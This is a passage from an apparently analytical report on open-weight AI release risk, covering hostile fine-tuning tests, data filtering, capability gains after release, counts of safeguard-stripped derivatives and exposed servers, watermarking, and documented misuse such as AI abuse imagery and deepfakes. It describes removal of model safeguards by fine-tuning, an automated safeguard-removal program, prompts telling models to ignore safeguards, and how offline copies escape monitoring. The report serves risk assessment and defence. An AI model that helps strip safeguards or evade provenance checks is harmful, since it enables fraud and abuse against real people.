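OpenAI showed its methods to outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. TroubleshootingBench was one result. OpenAI expected little gain from using stronger software around the model in all the tests, so it declined that proposal, which the reviewers had also marked as urgent. The proposal addressed the main weakness of a worst-case test, which finds only the best result among the methods the developer tried, when another method may do better. The model card therefore describes its cyber scores as probable lower bounds.

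Wallace and colleagues list several limits in their method that might have kept the scores down. Their cyber training material included no real, previously unknown software flaws, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not put back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In February 2026 the machine-learning professor David Krueger made the general point to the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

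Even so, OpenAI went further than its competitors. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. According to its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta released a 32-billion-parameter coding model without such a test because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta found the model no more dangerous than three open rivals. It solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, and the rivals solved between 7 and 11.

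Meta's comparison has a weakness that fine-tuning would have fixed. One rival, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described how to solve a challenge but did not carry out the steps. This may have been a mild form of refusal, in which case its score understates its ability. Meta acknowledges that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it. Meta's assumption about attackers also leaves out skilled teams that remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

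OpenAI and Meta stated which attackers they were worried about. Zhang argues that developers often leave this implicit or describe it inconsistently, and proposes that they specify an attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon before testing. For open weights, the time horizon may be the hardest of these to simulate, because an attacker who waits three years can use methods that testers don't have today.

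### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can also try to lower a model's maximum capability. Trained refusals leave its knowledge in place, so some researchers have tried to remove that knowledge after training, a method called "unlearning". Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

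In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents related to these threats and some without. The strictest filter removed every document that a keyword list flagged, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total, while a milder version used a second program to restore some harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

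The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous biology. The standard question set is easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and in a second version they scored each possible answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

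O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as the safeguards the researchers added after training for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. The same fine-tuning restored none of the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

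The protection failed when the prompt contained the relevant information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the matching abstract. Circuit breaking was enough to prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds beyond the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool can also read it without the model's help. But a novice may not know what to look for or how to apply what they find. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, but knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is at a similar disadvantage on complex, realistic tasks.

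The resistance to fine-tuning was also modest in absolute terms. The full 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable training material may be the greater obstacle. The fairly harmless documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Outside tests often find safeguards less durable than first reported. Casper and colleagues found that defences said to withstand thousands of examples or more had survived only several hundred steps when others attacked them.

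OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction, they found no clear difference in biology. Casper and colleagues infer that the details of the filtering matter. It is also unclear whether filtering could work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

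### Why a measured maximum expires

Suppose that C(t) is the highest score anyone could get from a fixed set of weights at time t, using the methods known by then and a given budget. The developer's test finds a score Ĉ. Apart from measurement error, Ĉ can't exceed C(0), because the developer's methods are among those that exist at release. C(t) can only rise, because people keep the old methods and add new ones. The shortfall at time t is therefore

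C(t) − Ĉ = [C(0) − Ĉ] + [C(t) − C(0)]

Laboratory tests before release can understate what a model will later be able to do, either because the developer missed something or because people learn more after release. More effort or better reviewers can reduce what the developer misses, but testing beforehand cannot measure what people learn later. A leading laboratory has some protection, since it may already use methods that outsiders will discover later. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the training system it used for its own reasoning models, so the results probably covered some of what the public would be able to do in the following months.

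In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after its original training, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it better, surrounding it with helpful software, choosing the best of several answers and generating new training data. They compared these methods by estimating how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most methods matched the effect of more than 5 times as much computing, and some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. On these figures, a method costing under $100,000 could make a $10 million model perform like one that cost over $50 million, though only on the tasks that the method helps with.

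About a year later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a large gain in *s1*, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already released. They fine-tuned it on only 1,000 difficult questions, each with a written-out chain of reasoning. They also controlled how long it reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue whenever it was about to stop too early. On AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students, longer reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's score from 50 to 57 per cent without further training. The model beat OpenAI's closed o1-preview by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics.

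In the same month, January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller, older Qwen and Llama models on solutions from its large reasoning model, R1. This procedure, called distillation, used about 800,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, about 16 points above the model that Muennighoff and colleagues made from a Qwen model of the same size. The distilled models improved on the originals, and the largest Qwen and Llama versions beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The same analysis reports that reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's own R1-Zero from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and that taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent.

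DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's solutions. The result was clearly worse than the distilled version on every test. A developer whose worst-case test relied on reinforcement learning alone would have underestimated what the Qwen weights could do, and before R1 existed, it could not have used R1 as a teacher. Wallace and colleagues tried imitating a stronger model in cybersecurity and gained nothing, but their teacher was only a precursor of o3, and later teachers may be much better. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced the reasoning in their examples, which had come from a Google model, with reasoning from R1.

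*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same Qwen experiment, concludes that a model able to reason after 1,000 examples must already have had the ability latent in its weights. If so, a more thorough tester might have found these gains before release. But this explanation was available only after somebody had found the method. A developer deciding whether to publish cannot distinguish an ability that nobody yet knows how to bring out from one that does not exist.

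The gains also differ greatly between subjects. In OpenAI's model card, switching the same gpt-oss-120b weights from the shortest reasoning setting to the longest raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.3 to 95.8 per cent. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general and academic knowledge, rose only from 85.9 to 90.0 per cent. MMLU left less room for improvement, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which tested 14 reasoning models, also found little benefit from longer reasoning on questions that depend on knowledge. Wallace and colleagues found that letting several copies of gpt-oss vote did not improve its biology scores.

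A worst-case test may therefore stay valid longer for biology than for cybersecurity, because a model can't work out a missing fact by reasoning, while success in cybersecurity depends on planning and persistence. General weaknesses limited gpt-oss in the cyber tests, and later training could plausibly fix them. In 2026, Z.ai more than doubled its reported ExploitBench score from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 with further training on the same base model. The difference between biology and cybersecurity would shrink if people gave the model good search tools or the missing documents.

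### How large a safety margin would have to be

A developer can reply that it will allow for later gains by publishing a model only if

Ĉ + m < T

where T is the score at which the model would become dangerous and m is a safety margin. Engineers design bridges in this way without knowing every future load. Tse and colleagues accept the principle and argue that the level of concern should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They recommend setting it by an overall judgement of the model's capabilities, the likely attackers, the conditions of use and society's defences.

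To put a number on m, researchers would need a record of past gains. They could take models released in earlier years, apply today's best methods with a fixed budget, and compare the results with the best that anyone could have achieved at release. They would have to do this for dangerous abilities as well as mathematics. Suppose that they had such gains for n models and set the margin at the largest. If a new model is no different in kind from the earlier ones, each of the n + 1 gains is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one exceeds the margin is

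1 / (n + 1)

With four past models that chance is 20 per cent. Getting it down to 5 per cent would take 19.

Nineteen models would be easy to find, but they would not provide 19 independent observations, because the reasoning methods that spread in early 2025 improved many models at once. A sample from those years would count that one advance many times, making it a poor basis for estimating how often to expect another. The record also has to be as long as the forecast, so a five-year margin requires models at least five years old, which were much weaker than those a developer would want to assess now. Extending the results to larger models is risky, because Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without them widens as models get larger.

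Some test scores are too high or too low to support any margin. A model that scores 95.8 per cent on AIME has almost no room to show further gains. Every unaided model scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks, and a zero does not distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that was nowhere close.

The threshold T is uncertain too. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, and benchmark scores are only an indicator of that help. In biology, the margin below High may have been narrow. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but in July 2025, as a precaution, it treated its next major agent, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. A month later OpenAI released weights that, after fine-tuning, performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests.

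Nobody appears to have estimated how large such a margin should be for a released model. The work of Davidson and colleagues comes closest. Based on it, a developer could ask whether a model trained with 20 times as much computing would cross the threshold, and would have reason to hold back the release if so. But Davidson and colleagues reviewed published improvements, some of which were equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in computing. Their review also predates the reasoning methods of 2025, and people can combine several improvements in one system. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still described such hidden abilities in open-weight models as poorly understood.

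A rough margin can still be useful for a model far below the threshold. If the model would remain harmless after a gain as large as any seen so far, the developer has a fairly good case for publishing it. For a model close to the threshold, the decision to publish depends on the choice of margin, and a developer with a commercial interest in publishing will usually make that choice.

Developers could also repeat the worst-case test after release. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training methods, tools or other important parts of a model change, and a developer could do the same when somebody else publishes a better method. The developer would then measure some of the later gains as they appear, and software maintainers, laboratories that make DNA and other defenders would learn that an old model had become more capable.

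## Counting copies and derivatives after release

Before retesting an old model with better methods, a developer needs to know whether people still use it and how they have modified it. The developer can look for evidence on model-sharing sites, on publicly accessible servers, and in the records of companies that run open models for customers. Researchers have used such sources to count millions of downloads, thousands of derivatives and about 175,000 servers, but none of these figures measures misuse, and most do not measure use.

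### Downloads

Hugging Face publishes download figures for repositories, the folders in which accounts store a model's files. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj searched the site for words that people use to advertise models without safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories of text models under 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The true total was higher because 837 of the repositories had no download figure. By comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The journal published a notice about the article in January 2026, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

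Download counts can overstate or understate how many people have a model. Someone who runs a model on a freshly rented machine every night may download it 365 times a year, while a student who gives a friend a copy on a memory stick adds nothing to the count. Nobody can correct the total without knowing how common each practice is.

The total also depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses, identified 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That makes about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's total, although the study's record of new models ends half a year earlier than Sokhansanj's. The average is a poor guide to a typical model because a few models had a large share of the downloads. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million, so the top ten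 had at least 14 per cent of the total.

Download figures therefore measure distribution, and only roughly. They do not distinguish a fraudster from a researcher who studies fraud.

### Derivatives on hosting sites

A public listing at least shows that a derivative exists and that anyone can get it, but the model may not behave as labelled. To test this, Sokhansanj gave 50 requests, most of them plainly unsafe, to 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified ones, and larger models were not consistently more compliant. This suggests that most of the labels are accurate, though 20 models are a small sample of the 8,608.

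*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its searches found 17,727 candidates. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify them and discarded 30 per cent as false positives, so counts that rely on keywords alone may be too high.

| Study | Latest data | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
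| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | March 2025 | Text models without safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text-model repositories matching keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories that GPT-5 linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |

The three numbers do not form a trend, because the studies used different definitions. Even within one study, there are far more repositories than distinct models. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, only 3,471 were original modifications. Another 8,164 were repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were merged models and training datasets.

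One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies under other people's accounts, so removing the producer's page would leave most of those copies available. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 copies, 11 per cent of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face. A researcher who repeated the count would find fewer listings, but anyone who had downloaded those files could still use them.

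Trends in the listings can also change abruptly. In Sokhansanj's data, growth appeared to slow towards August 2025, apparently because developers were releasing fewer notable base models. Then, late in the year, someone published a program that automated the removal of safeguards. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November. Producers published about 89 original modified models a month before the program appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Extending the summer's trend would have missed the nearly fourfold increase in monthly output, which began within three months.

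Still, a developer watching the listings would have noticed the increase quickly. Public derivatives are fairly good evidence about the number of people able to attempt misuse (Nₜ in the formula for total misuse), because they show when the necessary skill drops. They do not show how many of those people want to do harm.

10a Labs also looked for evidence of intent in software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It found 1,643 projects that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classed 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. It classed the rest as ambiguous. This count comes closer to measuring misuse than a download figure does, but it covers only what was published. A project may have no users, and criminals have good reasons to keep their best tools private.

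The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, before the surge in modified models, so the surge cannot have started it. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a free program that makes models easy to run. A developer that counted only modified models would have misjudged when people began building on them.

Researchers can also map ordinary derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025) arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, each starting from a base model and linking every model to those derived from it. Repeating this mapping at intervals could show which old base models people still modify. But the links come from information recorded on the site, which is often incomplete. 10a Labs could not establish where the base model came from for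 777 of its 12,360 repositories. The trees also omit derivatives that nobody uploads.

### Servers that anyone can reach

An internet scan can find models on people's own machines if those machines accept outside requests. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for computers running Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan could find only computers whose owners had changed that setting, deliberately or by mistake.

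SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30 per cent of them were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Most hosts appeared only intermittently. The scan found 36 per cent of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. Some of the short-lived hosts may be home computers already counted under a different internet address.

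A scan shows that a model is installed and sometimes that it is running. This is better evidence of use than a download, but the researchers could not see what people asked the models to do. They also could not tell who was asking, because a stranger can send requests to an exposed machine at the owner's expense. Depending on the method, they could not assign between 16 and 19 per cent of hosts to any type of network.

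The closest SentinelLABS came to finding signs of misuse was a set of at least 201 hosts, about 0.1 per cent of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read only the instructions that a host revealed. The method would also tend to miss the models that 10a Labs and Sokhansanj counted, because a derivative whose safeguards are already gone needs no such instructions. However, some of the 201 owners may have wanted the model for nothing more harmful than writing violent fiction.

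### Records of hosting companies

Companies that run open models for paying customers have the best data on use. They can use their logs to count how many requests each model receives each month, and from how many accounts. A company that also reviews a sample of the requests could estimate a misuse rate for its own customers.

But people who want a model without safeguards may not use these companies. On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that connects customers to many hosted models, and found that only one of its 529 models lacked safeguards. Logs from a service like this would mostly record the use of models that still refuse some requests, by people who accept that a company can see what they type.

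Some companies sell access to models without safeguards. Venice.ai paid an outside developer to make one, and the company's logs could show a good deal about demand. But 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of that model on Hugging Face, so a customer who wanted to avoid the logs could download one. Logs also stop when a company retires a model, though people with their own copies may keep using it.

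### How long old models stay in use

If people abandon a model within a year, a developer that monitors it for a year has seen most of what will happen. Suppose that use starts at its peak and halves every h months. The share of all use that takes place after a monitoring window of w months is then

2^(−w/h)

If use of a model halves every six months, 25 per cent of its total use comes after the first twelve months. If use halves every two years, 71 per cent does. The share is larger if use rises before it declines, as it may when good derivatives take time to appear.

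None of the counts above is enough to estimate h, because none tracks a fixed set of weights from release until people stop using it. They offer only weak evidence about lifespan, the best of which comes from SentinelLABS's scan. Llama was the most common family of models, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days on which a host was reachable. This order held as the number of hosts grew. Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024, so it was about nine to eighteen months old during the scan, which appears to have run from March to December 2025. Alibaba and Google released Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 in 2025, but neither displaced its predecessor from the top three.

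This suggests that people keep older models for at least a year or so after better ones appear. However, the rankings count installed models, and people don't always delete what they no longer use. The average number of models per host rose from three to four during the scan, and SentinelLABS found that home machines in particular seemed to collect models but run them only intermittently. A family label can also cover several versions and many derivatives, so its continued presence in the rankings does not show that any one file stayed in use.

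People who make derivatives seem to switch to new base models faster than people who run models. According to 10a Labs, Chinese base models accounted for 1 per cent of new repositories without safeguards in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. An analyst who looked only at new derivatives might conclude that an older model was falling out of use when it was still installed on thousands of machines.

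Better data would be easy to collect. Hugging Face publishes downloads for the past month and for all time, but not how they changed over time, so researchers would have to save the figures regularly. A scan could record the exact version of each model and whether it was running. Download histories would still tend to understate how long a model stays in use, because someone who has a copy can use it for years without downloading it again.

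### Tracing a model's ancestry

Lineage inference means using a model's weights to work out whether it descends from another model, even if the uploader doesn't say so. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent. Casper and colleagues describe methods that have reconstructed family trees from weights alone, and statistical tests of whether developers trained two models independently. A developer could use these to find unlabelled derivatives of its model, and perhaps to enforce its licence. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use do not reliably carry over when people upload derivatives.

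Testing one pair of models takes little computation, but comparing all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face with one another would take about 1.7 trillion tests. Casper and colleagues say that even existing methods would need millions of comparisons, and that thousands of new models could arrive each day. At this scale, even a low error rate produces many false matches. Suppose that 2,000 of the 1.86 million models descend from a developer's chosen model, and that a test detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It would flag 1,980 real derivatives and 1,858 models that are not derivatives.

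Some kinds of descent are also hard to detect. Existing methods mostly assume a single parent, so they do not handle models made by merging several others. They also work poorly on distilled models, because a distilled model need not share any weights with its teacher. They were not designed for cases where someone deliberately disguises a model's origin.

A weight watermark is a mark the developer puts in the model before release. It can be a pattern of tiny changes to the weights, which someone with the file can check, or an unusual behaviour that identifies the model when a tester gives it the right prompt. Some marks also appear in the text a model writes. These would be especially useful for studying misuse, because an investigator could test a scam message without having the model that produced it. The simplest version adds the mark as the model generates text, but anyone running their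 own copy can turn that off, whereas a mark stored in the weights is harder to remove.

Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes, including fine-tuning, merging and compression, can make current text watermarks undetectable. Many users compress models to fit them on their machines, so a mark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it. SentinelLABS found that 72 per cent of the model formats in its scan used strong, 4-bit compression. Some marks in the weights withstand more of these changes, but distillation or a combination of changes can defeat them. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can also forge marks on AI-generated content, which could lead an investigator to blame the wrong model.

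Tse and colleagues nevertheless consider these methods worthwhile, because they make anonymous misuse harder and can help identify a model after an incident. A mark that survived in only some copies would still give a developer evidence it now lacks. But developers do not appear to have adopted the methods widely. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of either method.

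### A copy that escapes every count

Suppose that in January 2026 a group of fraudsters downloads a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, about the most common size in Sokhansanj's collection. They copy the file to four more computers and disconnect all five from the internet. They fine-tune the model on messages from their earlier frauds, then use it to write 1,000 messages a day for three years, or about 1.1 million in total. They carry the text to another machine to send it.

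Hugging Face records one download. If the group chose a repackaged copy, the download appears under another user's account, where the model's developer may not look. The fine-tuned version never appears among the derivatives because the group doesn't upload it. A scan cannot reach the group's computers, and no hosting company has a log of the requests. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that models without guardrails do not need the internet to work.

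Lineage inference cannot help either, because no investigator has the file. A watermark in the text might help, but only if it survived the compression and fine-tuning and someone tested the messages for it. Meanwhile, a researcher whose software downloads the same model every night for a harmless experiment adds 1,095 downloads over the three years. The first outside sign of the fraudsters' version would probably be a complaint from a victim, who could not tell which model wrote the message.

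## Misuse reported long after release

Some misuse becomes known because a victim complains, an investigator finds the tool, or the person responsible describes it in public. There are such reports for the image generator Stable Diffusion and the text models GPT-J, Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the best-known came between eight months and just over two years after release. For these reports to support the claim that early monitoring misses later misuse, the misuse itself must have begun late and involved the model in question. Even then, the model's release may have added little harm if another model would have worked as well.

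### Stable Diffusion and the warnings before its release

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and expected some misuse. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the licence made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically, and the download included a classifier meant to block unwanted images. ActuIA noted that users could switch the classifier off. Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that it released the model openly to give everyone access and let developers build on it.

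Critics had a clearer idea of what would go wrong. A few days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) described a controversy over the model, which lacked the filters OpenAI used to stop its closed model, DALL-E 2, from depicting public figures. People were already using the leaked weights to make nude pictures of celebrities. Misuse was therefore visible from the start, and anyone who looked at the right forum in the first week would have seen sexual images of real people made without their consent.

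Evidence from the first week could not show how easy it would become to teach the model a particular person's face, or how many people would use it to make images of child sexual abuse. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet*, reported for the Associated Press that Stability AI had added filters to newer versions. But people could still get the older, unfiltered versions, which David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told the reporters were "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for people making explicit content involving children.

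### Abuse imagery from 2023 to 2026

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed, began monitoring AI-made material in early 2023 and saw the first examples that spring. By June, its analysts had found only seven web addresses with such imagery on the open web. Reports from the public then led them to forums on the dark web, which people can reach only with anonymity software. In September, they examined 11,108 AI images from one of these forums. According to IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023), 2,978 of the images broke UK law, and 2,562 of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real photographs.

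Between June and October, known misuse grew from seven addresses to thousands of images. Some of that growth was a real increase in misuse, but much of it probably came from searching in a new place. Nobody knows how many of the September images offenders could have made, or had already made, six months earlier.

The IWF's later figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Period | What the IWF counted | Number |
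|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reports it acted on that contained illegal AI imagery | 51 |
| September 2023 | Illegal AI images on one dark web forum | 2,978 |
| 2024 | Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 |
| 2025 | Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 491 |
| 2025 | Realistic AI images and videos | 8,029 |
| January to June 2026 | Realistic AI images, without videos | 6,310 |

A report usually concerns one web address, which may hold a single picture or hundreds. IWF placed 42 of the 51 reports from 2023 in the more serious legal category, which appears to match the realistic imagery in the later counts. If it does, these reports rose from 42 in 2023 to 193 in 2024 and 491 in 2025, with the last two figures taken from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But the number of individual images and videos rose by only 14 per cent in 2025, according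 to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

Video explains part of the difference. The IWF found 13 realistic AI videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Subtracting the videos from the totals leaves about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, a fall of about a third. An analyst who tracked only still images would have concluded that the problem was shrinking in 2025, even though realistic video became common that year. But Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found 40 per cent more still images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

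IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that AI videos were still only about 5 per cent of the criminal videos that analysts assessed in 2025 (3,443 of 63,682). However, 65 per cent of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the others. AI-generated imagery also harms real children. Offenders train models on photographs of past victims to make new images of them, and some children have found altered pictures of themselves. A British service that helps children get intimate images blocked received 397 reports in 2025 of pictures that the child believed someone had faked or manipulated. In 2026 it passed that number by the summer.

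All these counts depend on analysts recognising AI imagery. Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell such imagery from photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. As image quality improves, a larger share may pass as real, and the counts would then understate the growth. More searching and more public awareness would have the opposite effect.

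It is also hard to establish how much of this imagery came from Stable Diffusion, because the totals do not identify the model behind each image. In 2023 the evidence came from specialists who had read offenders' discussions. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said that companies with closed models, such as OpenAI, appeared to have been more successful at blocking this use. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues still described modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making such imagery. Casper and colleagues make the same claim, but the two works share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other. The version of Stable Diffusion that Stability AI released in 2022 makes still images, so newer tools must account for most of the videos.

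### Derivatives made to depict real people

The rise of deepfakes, realistic fake images of identifiable people, is better documented because many people publish the models that make them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 such models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which opened in November 2022 as a site for sharing image generators. Those models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total.

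The tag is misleading because not all the targets were famous. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A few enthusiasts uploaded many of the models. One account uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 accounts uploaded only one.

Four in five of these models used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues consider this kind of fine-tuning the main reason for the increase, since a hobbyist could do it on a good home computer. It raised the number of capable actors in the formula for total misuse without any new decision by Stability AI.

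Uploads grew from November 2022 and jumped in August 2024, two years after the release of Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs had just released Flux, a better open-weight image model that was also easier to adapt. In December 2024, people uploaded almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models.

To see which base models people were using, Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 derivatives of the two families on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. They used each derivative's name and description to judge whether it targeted a real person.

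| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those models on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

About 96 per cent of the targets were women. The Flux models collected nearly as many downloads in five months as the Stable Diffusion models had in a little over two years, so their monthly rate was about five times as high. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the sample included only models whose names mentioned one of the families and may have missed older derivatives of Stable Diffusion. The sample also accounts for only about a tenth of the downloads of "Celebrity" models. Still, the change in December 2024 is hard to dismiss, because 44 per cent of the new low-rank adaptations of Flux on Civitai that month targeted a real person.

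Evidence of misuse that comes too late to inform one release can still inform the next. A forecaster in 2022 would have had to predict that a low-compute fine-tuning method would spread and that a successor model would account for much of the misuse. Black Forest Labs had an easier task in August 2024 because it could draw on two years of public evidence about how people had used a very similar model.

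Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and could not count the images that other people made. Downloads of these models are stronger evidence of misuse than downloads of a general model, because uploaders made these models to depict a named person and none of the Hugging Face descriptions mentioned consent. The number of sexual images made with them is unknown. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude", but Civitai banned suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

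### Rules and laws that followed

The rules of hosting sites seem to have mattered. Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their consent, while Civitai at that time moderated the example images on a model's page but left most of the models alone. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. Civitai did act against models optimised for child abuse imagery. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them, and the researchers found none there that were designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. Such rules do not cover models exchanged privately.

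Laws aimed at the image generators came more slowly. Possessing AI-made abuse images was already a crime in the UK, because a 1978 statute covers realistic fakes and a 2009 statute covers drawings and cartoons. In September 2023, a South Korean court sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for making 360 such images with AI. These laws dealt with images, and the UK government did not introduce an offence covering the generators until February 2025, two and a half years after the release of Stable Diffusion. It applies to making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator designed for child abuse imagery, and the maximum sentence for developing one is five years in prison. IWF (2026) has since used its half-year figures to press the European Union to act as well.

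The UK first banned sharing sexual deepfakes of adults and later announced that it would also criminalise making them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic images. In the United States, several states had passed laws before President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent.

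These measures can reduce later misuse, mainly by deterring the people who make and distribute derivatives, but the original weights remain in circulation. Sexton told the Associated Press that nobody can regulate what people do on computers in their own bedrooms.

### GPT-J, a forum bot and a seller's claim

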